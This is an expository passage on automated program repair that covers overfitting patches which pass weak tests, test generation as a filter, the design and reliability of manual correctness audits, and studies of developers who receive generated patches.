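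Experiments with language models broadly support this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write solutions to short programming exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the solutions that passed the original tests on much larger test suites. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the larger suites more often than stronger models' did, mostly because of exercises with poor tests. The study used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and had them write new functions rather than repair old ones, but selection by tests works the same way in both tasks.

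Better models lower the share of wrong patches among those that pass, but harder tasks raise it because they lower p. A model that solves 80% of one set of tasks and 5% of another would have a much larger share of wrong patches on the second set, even with equally good tests. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this difference. The share can also rise again when people give a better model harder work.

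### Retrying until something passes

At p = 0.05 and b = 0.2, a single attempt gives a correct patch 5% of the time and a wrong patch that passes the tests 19% of the time. The patch fails the other 76% of the time, and the obvious response is to try again. The next table assumes that attempts are independent and that the tool stops at the first patch that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | Nothing passes |
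|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 5 | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | under 1% |

Retrying turns most of the failures into accepted patches, but 79% of passing patches are wrong however many attempts the tool makes. The chance of a correct result can therefore never exceed 21%. Iyengar proves this limit in a general form that also covers tests that reject correct answers. The limit is the same if the tool collects all the passing patches and picks one at random instead of stopping at the first.

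If the tests accepted no wrong patches, retrying would be much more useful. Twenty attempts, each with a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), would give a correct patch 64% of the time and no passing patch the rest of the time.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes retrying less useful than these figures suggest. In one of Iyengar's examples, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On a task that a model can never solve, every patch that passes is wrong, and at b = 0.2 there is a 99% chance that one will pass within 20 attempts.

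Because tasks vary in difficulty, a patch found after many failures is also more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first attempt. Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is 0.6 for half of the tasks and 0.05 for the other half, and that b, the chance that an incorrect patch passes the tests, is 0.2 for both. Of the patches that pass on the first attempt, 29% are wrong. By the sixth attempt, nearly all of the easier tasks already have a passing patch, and 77% of the patches that pass on that attempt are wrong.

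Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions to each HumanEval exercise and simulated a user who stops at the first one that passes. They counted a correct solution as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often under ten. When the loss from a wrong solution was larger than the gain from a correct one, the best number for some weak models was zero. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the early stopping point to differences in difficulty, because the exercises that need more attempts tend to be harder and so more prone to wrong solutions that pass. If all the exercises had been equally hard, each further attempt would have been equally worthwhile or harmful, and there would have been no reason to stop partway.

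### Adding tests during the search

Extra tests lower b, but their effect also depends on when the tool uses them. Rejecting a wrong patch after the search leads to a correct fix only if the tool's candidates also include a correct one. In the standard version of Prophet, the first plausible patch was wrong for seven bugs, and only four of these had a correct patch in the search space.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar result for Opad, a tool that generates inputs and rejects patches that make the program crash or misuse memory. Opad rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labeled as overfitting. But when its developers built it into SPR, SPR correctly fixed only one more bug.

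Tests added during the search can lead a tool to a different patch, which may be correct. Coding agents use tests this way when they write a test, run it and revise their code. But a test with a wrong expected output can steer the search toward a wrong patch or make the tool discard a correct one.

Automatic test generators are especially prone to this, because they often have no source for the expected output except the program itself. They run it on a new input and record what it returns. That works for checking whether a later change alters existing behavior, but a program that needs repair is already wrong on some inputs. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5, a generator would produce a test that correctly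 expects 10. For 10 and 8, it would produce a test that expects 2 instead of 18, and a patch would have to preserve the bug to pass it.

Yu and colleagues designed UnsatGuided to filter out such tests and tried it with Nopol, a repair tool that corrects `if` conditions in Java programs or adds missing ones. Nopol runs the tests to work out when a condition would have to be true or false for all of them to pass. It then constructs the condition with a constraint solver, a program that searches for a formula meeting a set of logical requirements. UnsatGuided first runs Nopol with only the developers' tests. If Nopol finds a patch, UnsatGuided adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps a test if Nopol can still find a patch. Otherwise, it discards the test on the assumption that it probably contradicts the developers' tests. Because each rerun has a time limit,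 UnsatGuided can also discard a good test that only slows Nopol down.

A toy program from their paper shows when this works. The program should add 1 to the numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but it also subtracts 1 from 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the developers' tests cover 0, 1, 7 and 10. A repair tool might pass these tests by adding 1 to every number from 1 to 9. A generated test for 8 has the correct expected output, 7, so the tool has to end the range at 7. Another generated test, for 5, has the wrong expected output, 4. No single range can include 1 and 7 but leave out 5, so UnsatGuided discards that test.

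Now suppose the developers' tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8. The tool might end the range at 6, leaving the program wrong for 7. A generated test for 7 wrongly expects 6, the buggy program's answer. The patched program gives the same answer, so UnsatGuided finds no contradiction and keeps the test. The correct patch then fails that test. The filter therefore catches wrong expectations only where the developers' tests already determine the right behavior, and misses them where the tool most needs more tests.

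Yu and colleagues ran the experiment on 224 bugs from Defects4J using the test generator EvoSuite, usually with 30 different random seeds per bug. Nopol alone produced patches for 42 bugs, and they judged only two correct. To see how the others failed, they ran the generated tests on them, replacing any wrong expected outputs with those of the developers' fixed version. They found that 19 patches caused regressions, breaking something that worked before, and 13 were incomplete fixes, still giving wrong results for some inputs affected by the bug. Six patches had both faults. Another 14 were wrong although no generated test exposed a fault.

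UnsatGuided reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 patches and made them worse in two. It had little effect on the incomplete fixes, of which two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. The regression result may slightly overstate the improvement, because Yu and colleagues judged the patches partly with the tests that had guided each repair.

A test generator takes its expected outputs from the buggy program. Where the program already works, those outputs are correct, and the tests help protect that behavior from a bad patch. For inputs affected by the bug, the generator can record only wrong outputs. Yu and colleagues argue that any method that strengthens a repair with tests of this kind will have the same limit.

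Seventeen bugs had tests with wrong expectations. UnsatGuided removed all of these tests for four bugs but kept some or all of them for the other 13. In most of those cases, the incomplete fix did not get worse, because the patch was already wrong on some of the affected inputs.

With the generated tests, both of Nopol's correct patches stayed correct, and Yu and colleagues found one wrong patch that became correct, for a bug in the Apache Commons Math library. The program raised an error when the product of two values was zero or more, and the developers changed it to raise the error only when the product was positive. Nopol's first patch kept the original condition but also required the product to be negative. Both conditions could never be true at once, so the patch disabled the check. With the generated tests, Nopol usually added a requirement that the product not be zero, which is equivalent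 to the developers' fix.

The same group had also tried using generated tests after the search. In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), they had a Java version of GenProg list all the plausible patches it could find, then picked the one that failed the fewest generated tests. They could not reject every patch that failed a test, because a correct patch should fail any test that expects the buggy output. In the 2017 experiments, generated tests often changed which patch a tool returned but had little effect on whether that patch was correct.

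Using tests during the search also takes time. Nopol found most of its patches within a few minutes, but UnsatGuided took an average of an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs and more than ten hours for three. Wu and colleagues cite a study of small programs with written specifications, where larger test suites reduced overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct fixes found before time ran out.

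## How is a manual audit of patch correctness designed?

Tests cannot settle whether a patch is correct, so researchers have people examine a tool's patches to determine how many are right. The result depends on which patches they review, what they count as correct, who reviews them and with what evidence, and what happens when the reviewers cannot decide. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2016) fully describe how they made these decisions in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*.

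### An audit of 84 Java patches

Martinez and colleagues ran three repair tools, Nopol, jGenProg and jKali, on 224 bugs from four projects in Defects4J. jGenProg and jKali are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The team left out a fifth project, the Closure compiler, because its unusual test scripts did not work with their software. Each tool had up to three hours per bug and stopped at its first plausible patch. The tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs, since more than one tool often patched the same bug.

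One member of the team, the analyst, compared each patch with the developers' fix. The analyst judged a patch correct if it was identical to that fix or behaved the same, and incorrect if it did not really repair the bug or broke something that should have kept working. The analyst then presented the verdict to a colleague for review in a live session. Once they agreed, they wrote a short explanation and published it. If they disagreed or had doubts, they labeled the patch "unknown". Each patch took from a couple of minutes to several hours, and the whole audit took more than ten working days.

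| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 5 | 18 | 4 | 27 |
| jKali | 1 | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| Nopol | 5 | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| All three | 11 | 61 | 12 | 84 |

### A correct, an incorrect and an undecided patch

One of the correct patches is for a stopwatch class in the Apache Commons Lang library. When a user suspended the stopwatch and then stopped it, the program overwrote the time it had saved at the suspension. The developers made it save the time only if the stopwatch was running. Nopol put a different condition in the same place:

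```java
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)    // developers
if (stopTime < StopWatch.STATE_RUNNING)    // Nopol
```

Nopol's condition always has the same result as the developers', although it looks like a mistake because it compares a time with a constant that stands for a state. The constant equals 1. `stopTime` is −1 while the stopwatch is running, and after a suspension it holds a clock time in milliseconds, which is far larger than 1. The comparison therefore distinguishes these two states, and an earlier check has already ruled out all others. The auditors labeled the patch correct, though they found the developers' version easier to understand.

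jKali produced an incorrect patch for a method in Commons Math that should return an array of random values. The method crashed if it drew a value whose type did not fit the array. The developers fixed this by creating an array that accepts any type of object. jKali instead deleted the line that puts the values into the array. The method no longer crashes, but every entry in the array it returns is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The patch passes because the test calls the method for one value and checks only that the array has length one.

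The auditors could not decide whether jGenProg's patch for Chart-3, a bug in the charting library JFreeChart, was correct. The library stores the bounds of each data series, which are its lowest and highest values. When a program copied part of a series, the copy kept the bounds of the whole series. The developers fixed this by resetting the bounds in the copying code, whereas jGenProg's patch recalculates them every time the program adds an item to a series. To judge whether the two fixes are equivalent, a reviewer has to work out how copying, adding and the stored bounds interact.

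Ye and colleagues found that the repair tools Arja and DeepRepair had produced the same patch, which Arja's developers had called correct and DeepRepair's had called overfitting. After an email discussion with Ye and colleagues, the developers of DeepRepair and jGenProg agreed that the patch was correct.

### Which patches to review

The 11 correct patches make up 13% of the 84 that the auditors reviewed. They fix only nine different bugs, because all three tools correctly fixed the same bug in Commons Math. Those nine bugs are 19% of the 47 that received a patch and 4% of the 224 that the tools attempted. These percentages all describe the same results, so comparing one tool's share of patches with another's share of bugs is misleading.

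The 12 unknown patches add more uncertainty. If all of them were correct, the share of correct patches would be 27% instead of 13%. Leaving them out gives 15%, but that assumes they are correct as often as the others, which is doubtful if reviewers left them undecided because they were hard to judge.

The figures also describe only the first patch that each tool found. Martinez and colleagues note that a bug often has several plausible patches, sometimes dozens, and that a correct one may be among those they did not examine. But if an audit includes every patch, tools that produce many patches dominate the total. In a set of 638 patches that Ye and colleagues collected from 14 tools, Arja produced 172 of the 381 that researchers had labeled overfitting.

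Reviewing every patch is often impossible. Ye and colleagues mention one experiment that produced more than 66,000 plausible patches. Auditors can review a random sample to estimate the share of correct patches in the whole set. If they mainly want to find incorrect patches, they may prefer to review suspicious ones, such as those that behave differently from the reference patch on some generated input.

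Suppose 1,000 patches pass the tests and 100 of them are wrong. An automatic check flags 200 as suspicious, including 80 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who sample only flagged patches will find that about 40% are wrong, although only 10% of all passing patches are. To estimate the overall rate, they would also have to sample the 800 unflagged patches, which include the other 20 wrong ones. In Wang and colleagues' audit of coding agents, reviewers judged 22 of a sample of 77 suspicious patches incorrect. Wu and colleagues point out that applying this share to all 877 passing patches depends on assumptions about the sample.

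### Three criteria for correctness

The strictest criterion requires a patch to have the same text as the reference patch, apart from spacing and comments. Applying it takes almost no judgment. One of jGenProg's correct patches, for the bug Math-70, meets this criterion because it adds a missing argument to a function call exactly as the developers did, but the stopwatch patch would not.

Most audits therefore accept a patch that behaves the same as the reference patch, but auditors must decide how closely the behavior has to match. Ye and colleagues describe Math-93, a bug in code that adds up logarithms. The tool ACS fixed it with a formula that is mathematically equivalent to the developers' sum, but the developers had also stored precalculated answers for small inputs. For an input of 10, the developers' version returns 15.104412573075516 and the generated one returns 15.104412573075518.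 An exact comparison counts this as a difference in behavior, although a user would be unlikely to consider it a bug.

Auditors can instead ask whether the patch meets the stated requirement, regardless of what the reference patch does. Arja's patch for Math-86 raises an error when it receives an invalid number, while the developers' patch silently ignores the problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that the generated patch may be better.

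| Generated patch | Same text | Same behavior | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing argument (Math-70) | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopwatch condition (Lang-55) | no | yes | yes |
| Sum of logarithms (Math-93) | no | not to the last digit | yes |
| Error for an invalid number (Math-86) | no | no | yes, according to Ye and colleagues |
| Array of nulls (Math-8) | no | no | no |

Without a detailed written requirement to settle a case like Math-86, auditors rely on the reference patch. Martinez and colleagues assume that every reference patch in Defects4J is correct.

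*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, the 2015 draft of the study, defined an incorrect patch as any patch that was not equivalent to the reference patch. The later version counts a patch as incorrect only if the bug remains or the patch breaks something. This is fairer to alternative fixes, but a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch without any identifiable fault is neither correct nor incorrect under these definitions, so an auditor who applies them strictly has to label it unknown.

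### Written rules for equivalence

"Behaves the same" leaves a lot to the reviewer, and Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, tried to replace it with explicit rules. The developers of six repair tools had published their patches along with their verdicts. Liu and colleagues went through the patches labeled correct, looked at how each differed from the reference patch, and worked out which kinds of difference researchers were accepting. Their paper lists ten, including these:

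| Accepted difference | Developers' patch | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|
| Returns earlier | Adds "and there is no decimal point" to the condition in the final `return` | Returns false before that line if there is a decimal point |
| Writes out a method's code | Calls a method that rejects rates below 0 or above 1 | Makes the same two checks on the spot |
| Same exception, different message | Raises a number-format error with an explanation | Raises the same error without an explanation |
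| More null checks | Skips an item if either of two values is null | Skips it in those cases and in two others |

Some of these rules are safer than others. The early return is equivalent by simple logic that anyone can check. A reviewer who accepts a different error message assumes that the wording does not matter, which would be wrong for a program that displays the message or searches it for a phrase. Accepting a different message also conflicts with tests that require exact wording, like the scikit-learn one described earlier. The rule about null checks needs the most care. In Liu and colleagues' example, the generated patch also skips empty search strings, so it is equivalent only if skipping them does not change the result, and the reviewer still has to read the surrounding code to find out.

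Liu and colleagues applied the rules to patches that 16 tools produced for Defects4J bugs. They counted a patch as correct only if it was identical to the reference patch or fitted a rule. The share they counted as correct ranged from 1 of 31 for Nopol to 17 of 22 for ACS.

The auditors do not call the remaining patches incorrect, because their rules do not cover every way two patches can be equivalent. Nopol's other 30 patches are plausible, but nobody has shown them to be correct. Subtracting the correct patches from the total therefore does not give the number of overfitting ones.

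These results also show how much the choice of bugs matters. Six of jKali's 25 patches were correct, compared with 1 of 22 in the earlier audit. Three of the six were for the Closure compiler, which Martinez and colleagues had left out, and two were for Commons Lang, where jKali had found no patches in their run.

### Who reviews, and what they see

Martinez and colleagues had written all three tools they audited, so they knew how the tools worked but also had an interest in the results. Ye and colleagues say that developers usually assess their own tools' patches this way, and warn that it may bias reviewers toward calling patches correct. The rule of labeling a patch "unknown" if there is any doubt gives some protection, because the analyst must convince the reviewer before counting a patch as correct.

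The live sessions did not provide two independent opinions, however, because the reviewer heard the analyst's reasoning before reaching a verdict. Martinez and colleagues call their procedure a pilot and did not measure how often separate reviewers would agree. In an evaluation of DeepRepair, described on a web page titled *manual assessment*, three judges independently rated the same random sample of 30 patches, half from DeepRepair and half from jGenProg. Independent ratings let researchers count disagreements before settling them by discussion or majority vote. A later study with 35 professional developers used this approach on a larger scale.

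Reviewers may also be harsher or more lenient if they know who wrote a patch. Martinez and colleagues do not describe hiding which tool produced each patch, and removing the tools' names would not have helped much, because a patch that only deletes code is easy to recognize as jKali's. A stricter test would mix generated patches with developers' patches and hide the author of each. It would also show how often reviewers reject a fix that the project had accepted. One review by project maintainers, described later, used blinding.

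The evidence that reviewers need varies widely from patch to patch. Martinez and colleagues rated how hard each verdict was to reach:

- For 25 patches, reading the code of the patch was enough.
- For 38, the analyst had to fully understand the test.
- For 13, the analyst had to run the program in a debugger.
- Eight required expert knowledge that nobody on the team had.

Reviewers who saw only the changed lines would therefore have had enough information for fewer than a third of these patches. But the ratings do not always fit the labels. Martinez and colleagues define the expert category as patches that they could not validate, yet they labeled four of the eight patches in it as incorrect. They may have spotted a clear fault without understanding the rest of the fix, but a reader would need the written explanations to check.

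Reviewers in these audits also see the reference patch. It shows what the developers intended, but it can make incidental choices look like requirements, as with the stored logarithms in Math-93. The original bug report can help reviewers tell the two apart.

### Why a counterexample is stronger than a reading

A reviewer's verdict that two patches are equivalent depends on how well the reviewer understood the code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it, which is why Qi and colleagues supplied a test for every patch they rejected. Ye and colleagues, who include two members of the Martinez team, later tested ten of the eleven patches that the team had judged correct. They generated tests from the developers' fixed programs and ran them on the patches. The tests exposed faults in four of the ten, including one that the original auditors had rated easy to judge. The auditors accepted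 that those four labels had been wrong, which leaves at most seven correct patches.

Two patches for the bug Lang-43 show how a reader can miss a fault. The project's developers fixed the bug by adding the statement `next(pos)` inside an `if` block. The repair tool CapGen produced this exact fix, along with two others that insert the statement one or two lines earlier, where it runs whether or not the condition holds. CapGen's developers had labeled all three patches correct. Ye and colleagues found ten inputs that make the two misplaced versions run out of memory, and they think a reviewer would be unlikely to notice this fault just by reading the code.

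A counterexample is convincing only if its input is valid and its expected output is right. One generated test for Math-73 set the required accuracy of a calculation to about −1,397. The program compares this setting with absolute values, which are never negative, so the input is not valid. Arja's patch failed the test, but Ye and colleagues still judged the patch correct.

A search for counterexamples can also miss the inputs that expose an incorrect patch. In Math-53, the developers' method for adding two complex numbers checks that the second number exists before checking whether either number is invalid. Patches from CapGen and another tool, Jaid, reverse this order, so a missing number can cause a different error from the documented one. None of the generated tests revealed this, and Ye and colleagues found it only by reading the patches.

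In another example, Wu and colleagues report that DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch and the reference version differ, found tests exposing 39 of 79 possibly incorrect patches. The other 40 are still undecided. Counting them as correct could overstate the number of correct patches, because the search may have missed inputs that expose errors.

### Recording how a verdict was reached

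A label such as "correct" does not show how the auditors handled any of these decisions. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed recording five things about every verdict. The last column of the table shows their proposal applied to jKali's array of nulls.

| What to record | Details | jKali's patch for Math-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and visibility of the tests | Who wrote them and when, and what the repair tool could see | The project's own tests, which jKali used in its search |
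| Behavior covered | Which inputs and functions the tests check | The failing test checks the array's length but not its contents |
| Source of expected outputs | An assertion, a reference patch, a written requirement or a person | The test's assertion, then the developers' patch |
| Soundness of the run | Software versions, skipped tests, errors, timeouts and repeated runs | The patched program passed the full test suite |
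| How the label was decided | Reviewers, rules, counterexamples, disagreements and doubts | An analyst and a reviewer agreed that it was incorrect |

For the entry on visibility, Wu and colleagues count a test as visible even if the tool receives only a pass or fail result for a patch and uses it to choose the next one. A test is properly held out only if the tool has no access to its code or results until it has chosen a patch.

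Recording the details of the run helps readers spot results that depend on chance. Martinez and colleagues found a test in Defects4J whose result depended on the machine. Such a test can make a tool accept a patch that did nothing or reject one that worked.

Wu and colleagues do not combine the five entries into a score, because strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, thousands of generated tests are little help if their expected outputs come from the buggy program. They also distinguish "not established" from evidence that a safeguard was missing, so an incomplete description does not count as proof of a bad audit.

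They tried the record by filling it in for 33 published studies. They checked the entries against the original papers but did not have several people code the same studies independently, so they could not measure how often coders would agree. They have also not tested whether the record saves reviewers any work. Two auditors might still describe the same verdict differently, especially when they have to judge how much of the required behavior the tests cover.

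## How far can human verdicts on patches be trusted?

Most of the audits described so far depend on one or two researchers, who had often written the tools they were judging. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) checked such verdicts by having 35 professional developers independently judge 189 of the same patches.

### Five verdicts on each patch

Eight repair tools produced the 189 patches, 95 of which came from Nopol. The research groups behind Nopol, ACS and S3 had already published verdicts on all of them. Le and colleagues split the developers into seven groups of five and gave each group its own set of patches, so every patch received five verdicts. Nearly all the developers worked at two large software companies, and they had 3.5 years of experience on average.

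Developers used a web page that showed each generated patch next to the reference patch, with links to the source files and to the code and output of the failing tests. They answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to the question "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?" Le and colleagues used "the correct patch" to mean the reference patch, so a developer who followed the question strictly would answer "No" for a good fix that behaves differently from the reference.

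| Agreement among the five developers | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 95 | 23 | 118 (62.4%) |
| All agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 (82.0%) |
| A majority agreed | 152 | 35 | 187 (98.9%) |

If "I don't know" answers are ignored, reviewers agree on 37 more incorrect patches but no more correct ones. The 12 patches that a majority, but not all, of the reviewers called correct must therefore each have had at least one "No". They make up a third of the patches judged correct, whereas only about one in seven of those judged incorrect had a "Yes". One would expect this if a reviewer can reject a patch after finding one difference but has to rule out every difference to accept it.

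Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority on a patch and asked them to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complex expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one accepted the patch because its intention was similar to the reference patch's. Hasty reading and different standards therefore both contributed to the disagreement.

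None of the reviewers had written the original code or its fix. Le and colleagues argue that this mattered little because the patches were small, and the reviewers reached a definite answer in most cases. Larger patches may be harder for outsiders to judge. In Wang and colleagues' audit of coding agents, reviewers could not decide on 51 of 77 patches. People who know the project can also be inconsistent. In a later study, maintainers rejected some human fixes that their projects had already merged.

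### What the agreement scores mean

Two reviewers can agree often by luck. If each rejects 80% of patches at random, they will both reject 64% and both accept 4%, and so agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people exceed this chance level:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two reviewers actually agree on 90% of the patches, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Le and colleagues calculated kappa for pairs of developers and found an average of 0.691.

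They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of reviewers and allows for missing answers:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

This let them leave out the "I don't know" answers. Alpha was 0.734, so the developers disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance.

On one common scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, while on another, values from 0.67 to 0.80 count as only "fair". Le and colleagues note that scores in this range are normal for the human judgments used to test search engines. But kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it also depends on the mix of patches. If two reviewers each rejected 95% of patches, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and if they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be slightly below zero. Comparing kappa between studies is therefore risky when the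 share of correct patches differs.

High agreement also does not show that the verdicts are right, because people who compare the same two patches can all overlook the same input. A whole group could miss a fault like the misplaced statement in the Lang-43 patches.

### The tool authors' verdicts

Le and colleagues then compared the developers' majority verdicts with the verdicts the three research groups had published. They report only combined results for the groups, so the comparison cannot show whether one group was more lenient than another.

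| Research groups' verdict | Majority said incorrect | Majority said correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |

The research groups and the developers gave the same verdict on 166 of the 187 patches (88.8%). The groups accepted ten patches that the developers rejected (7% of those rejected) and rejected two that the developers accepted (6% of those accepted). Because these error rates are similar, the ten-to-two split is weak evidence that the groups were biased towards accepting patches. It could arise simply because far more of the patches were incorrect.

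Even unbiased errors make the tools look better, because most of the patches are wrong. The research groups counted 43 correct patches and the developers 35, so the published total was 23% higher. A direct test for bias would check whether the groups judged patches from their own tools more leniently than patches from competitors' tools, but Le and colleagues do not report that. Le and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since two of them had helped to write S3.

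The developers may not always have been right when they disagreed with the research groups. Each developer agreed to spend up to an hour on 27 patches, or little more than two minutes per verdict. Each patch received five verdicts, for a total of about 11 minutes of developer time. Martinez and colleagues, whose verdicts were among those being checked, had spent about an hour on each patch. The developers also took longer on the disputed patches than on the others, which suggests that the disputed ones were harder to judge. But Ye and colleagues' retest showed that Martinez and colleagues' longer audit had errors too.

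### What generated tests caught

The same study tried two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, on the 189 patches. DiffTGen searches for differences between two patches, while Randoop builds tests from random sequences of method calls and records what the reference version does. Le and colleagues gave Randoop 30 runs of up to five minutes each.

DiffTGen exposed 27 patches as incorrect and Randoop exposed 31. Seven patches were exposed by both, so the total was 51. By majority vote, the developers had judged all 51 incorrect, but they had also rejected 101 patches that neither tool exposed, so the generated tests caught a third of the patches the developers rejected. If every patch that survived both tools counted as correct, kappa between the tools and the developers' majority verdicts would be only 0.146. Le and colleagues recommend running such tools first to remove the clearly incorrect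 patches and having people judge the rest.

Agreement between a generated test and most reviewers may not settle whether a patch is correct. DiffTGen found a difference in GenProg's patch for Chart-3, the chart-bounds bug, and a majority of the developers in this study rejected the patch. It appears to be the same patch that the original auditors had left undecided and that the developers of two repair tools later agreed was correct. The developers in this study had to say whether the two versions behave the same, not whether the patch fixes the bug, so both verdicts could be reasonable.

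### Disagreement over what a valid fix requires

Reviewers agree much less when they have to choose their own criteria. For *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, a study at Google, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three of their own team judge 52 patches for five bugs. All the patches made the failing test pass. Each rater read the bug report and the reference patch, wrote a list of requirements for a valid fix, and applied it to every patch. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.31.

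The raters then judged the same patches using a colleague's list. Their new verdicts agreed moderately with their own earlier ones, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement was higher between two raters using the same list, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. Finally, the team agreed on a template, wrote one list per bug, and gave these to three new raters, who reached a kappa of 0.66.

Shi and colleagues repeated the exercise with shared lists of requirements on 115 patches for 48 bugs, and the three raters were unanimous on 81. For 15 of the other 34, a rater had overlooked a requirement on the list. Nine disputes were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, eight arose because the list was unclear, and only two were about whether the code worked. A shared list removes much of the disagreement about standards, but if the list is wrong, all the raters may make the same mistake.

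### Developers who receive a wrong patch

Reviewers in an audit know that their job is to find faults. A developer trying to fix a bug may be less critical of a patch that already passes the tests.

For *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 students, software engineers and online workers to fix up to five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, participants received either the name of the faulty method or one of two generated patches, both of which reportedly passed the tests. The researchers called one patch "high-quality" and the other "low-quality", based on how acceptable earlier survey respondents had found them.

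| Help received | Correct fixes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| "High-quality" patch | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
| "Low-quality" patch | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

The gain from the better patches was statistically significant, but the loss from the worse ones and the differences in time were not. On the hardest bug, 70% of the fixes made with the better patch were correct, compared with none of those made with either of the other kinds of help.

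These labels do not distinguish correct patches from overfitting ones. One of the two patches for a bug in Commons Math replaces the condition `fa*fb >= 0.0` with `fa*fb > 0.0 || fa*fb >= 0.0`, which is true in exactly the same cases.

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) directly tested the effect of overfitting patches. Forty computer science students each worked on four tasks drawn from nine Defects4J bugs, with about 30 minutes per task. They had the project's tests, and in three of the four tasks they also had a suggested patch that passed those tests. The suggestion was the reference patch, a correct patch from a repair tool or an overfitting patch, and participants did not know which. The researchers warned them that a bug may remain even when all the tests pass.

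| Suggested patch | Correct patch submitted | Overfitting patch submitted | Patch that failed the tests | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (40 tasks) | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting (40 tasks) | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from either source (89 results) | 83 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last row counts nine tasks twice, because for one bug the tool's patch and the reference patch were identical.

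With an overfitting suggestion, participants submitted 21 more overfitting patches than with no suggestion, but only seven fewer correct ones. The rest of the increase came from tasks that would otherwise have ended with no patch or with one that failed the tests, so a developer would at least have known that the bug was still there. The increase in overfitting patches was clearly statistically significant, while the drop in correct ones fell just short of the usual threshold.

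Participants noticed that something was wrong with the overfitting suggestions, rating them 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches. One wrote of having a "suspicion that the patch was not correct". But in 30 of the 40 tasks with an overfitting suggestion, participants could not explain the bug, and in 23 of those they submitted the suggestion anyway. They were about as willing to submit correct suggestions they did not understand. Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers did better, although all the participants were students.

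Participants took about 18 minutes per task with a correct suggestion, compared with 23.5 minutes with an overfitting suggestion and 24.9 with none.

Giving developers several patches does not necessarily help them. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) showed two groups of developers the faulty line in a C program and also gave one group five patches for it. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The group with the patches was no faster and produced no more correct fixes, though the study had only 12 developers and could have missed a moderate effect.

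There is less evidence about developers who work with a language model. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to have 60 freelance developers repair security flaws with and without a model, then run hidden tests on the patches. They expect use of the model to produce more patches that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the only two such patches came from students working without the model, but the pilot was too small to support a conclusion.

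### Giving reviewers more evidence

Two studies tested whether extra information helps people judge a patch. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), 20 students and professional developers each judged six patches as correct, incorrect or unsure. For half of the patches, they also saw a language model's explanation of how it had found the bug, including results from running the program. Participants took 30 to 40 minutes to judge all six patches, or about five to seven minutes per patch.

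The explanations did not significantly change how long participants took. Participants judged seven of the twelve patches more accurately with an explanation and two less accurately. Those who misjudged one of these two had accepted the model's reasoning without much scrutiny. For the other, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they said they needed more information.

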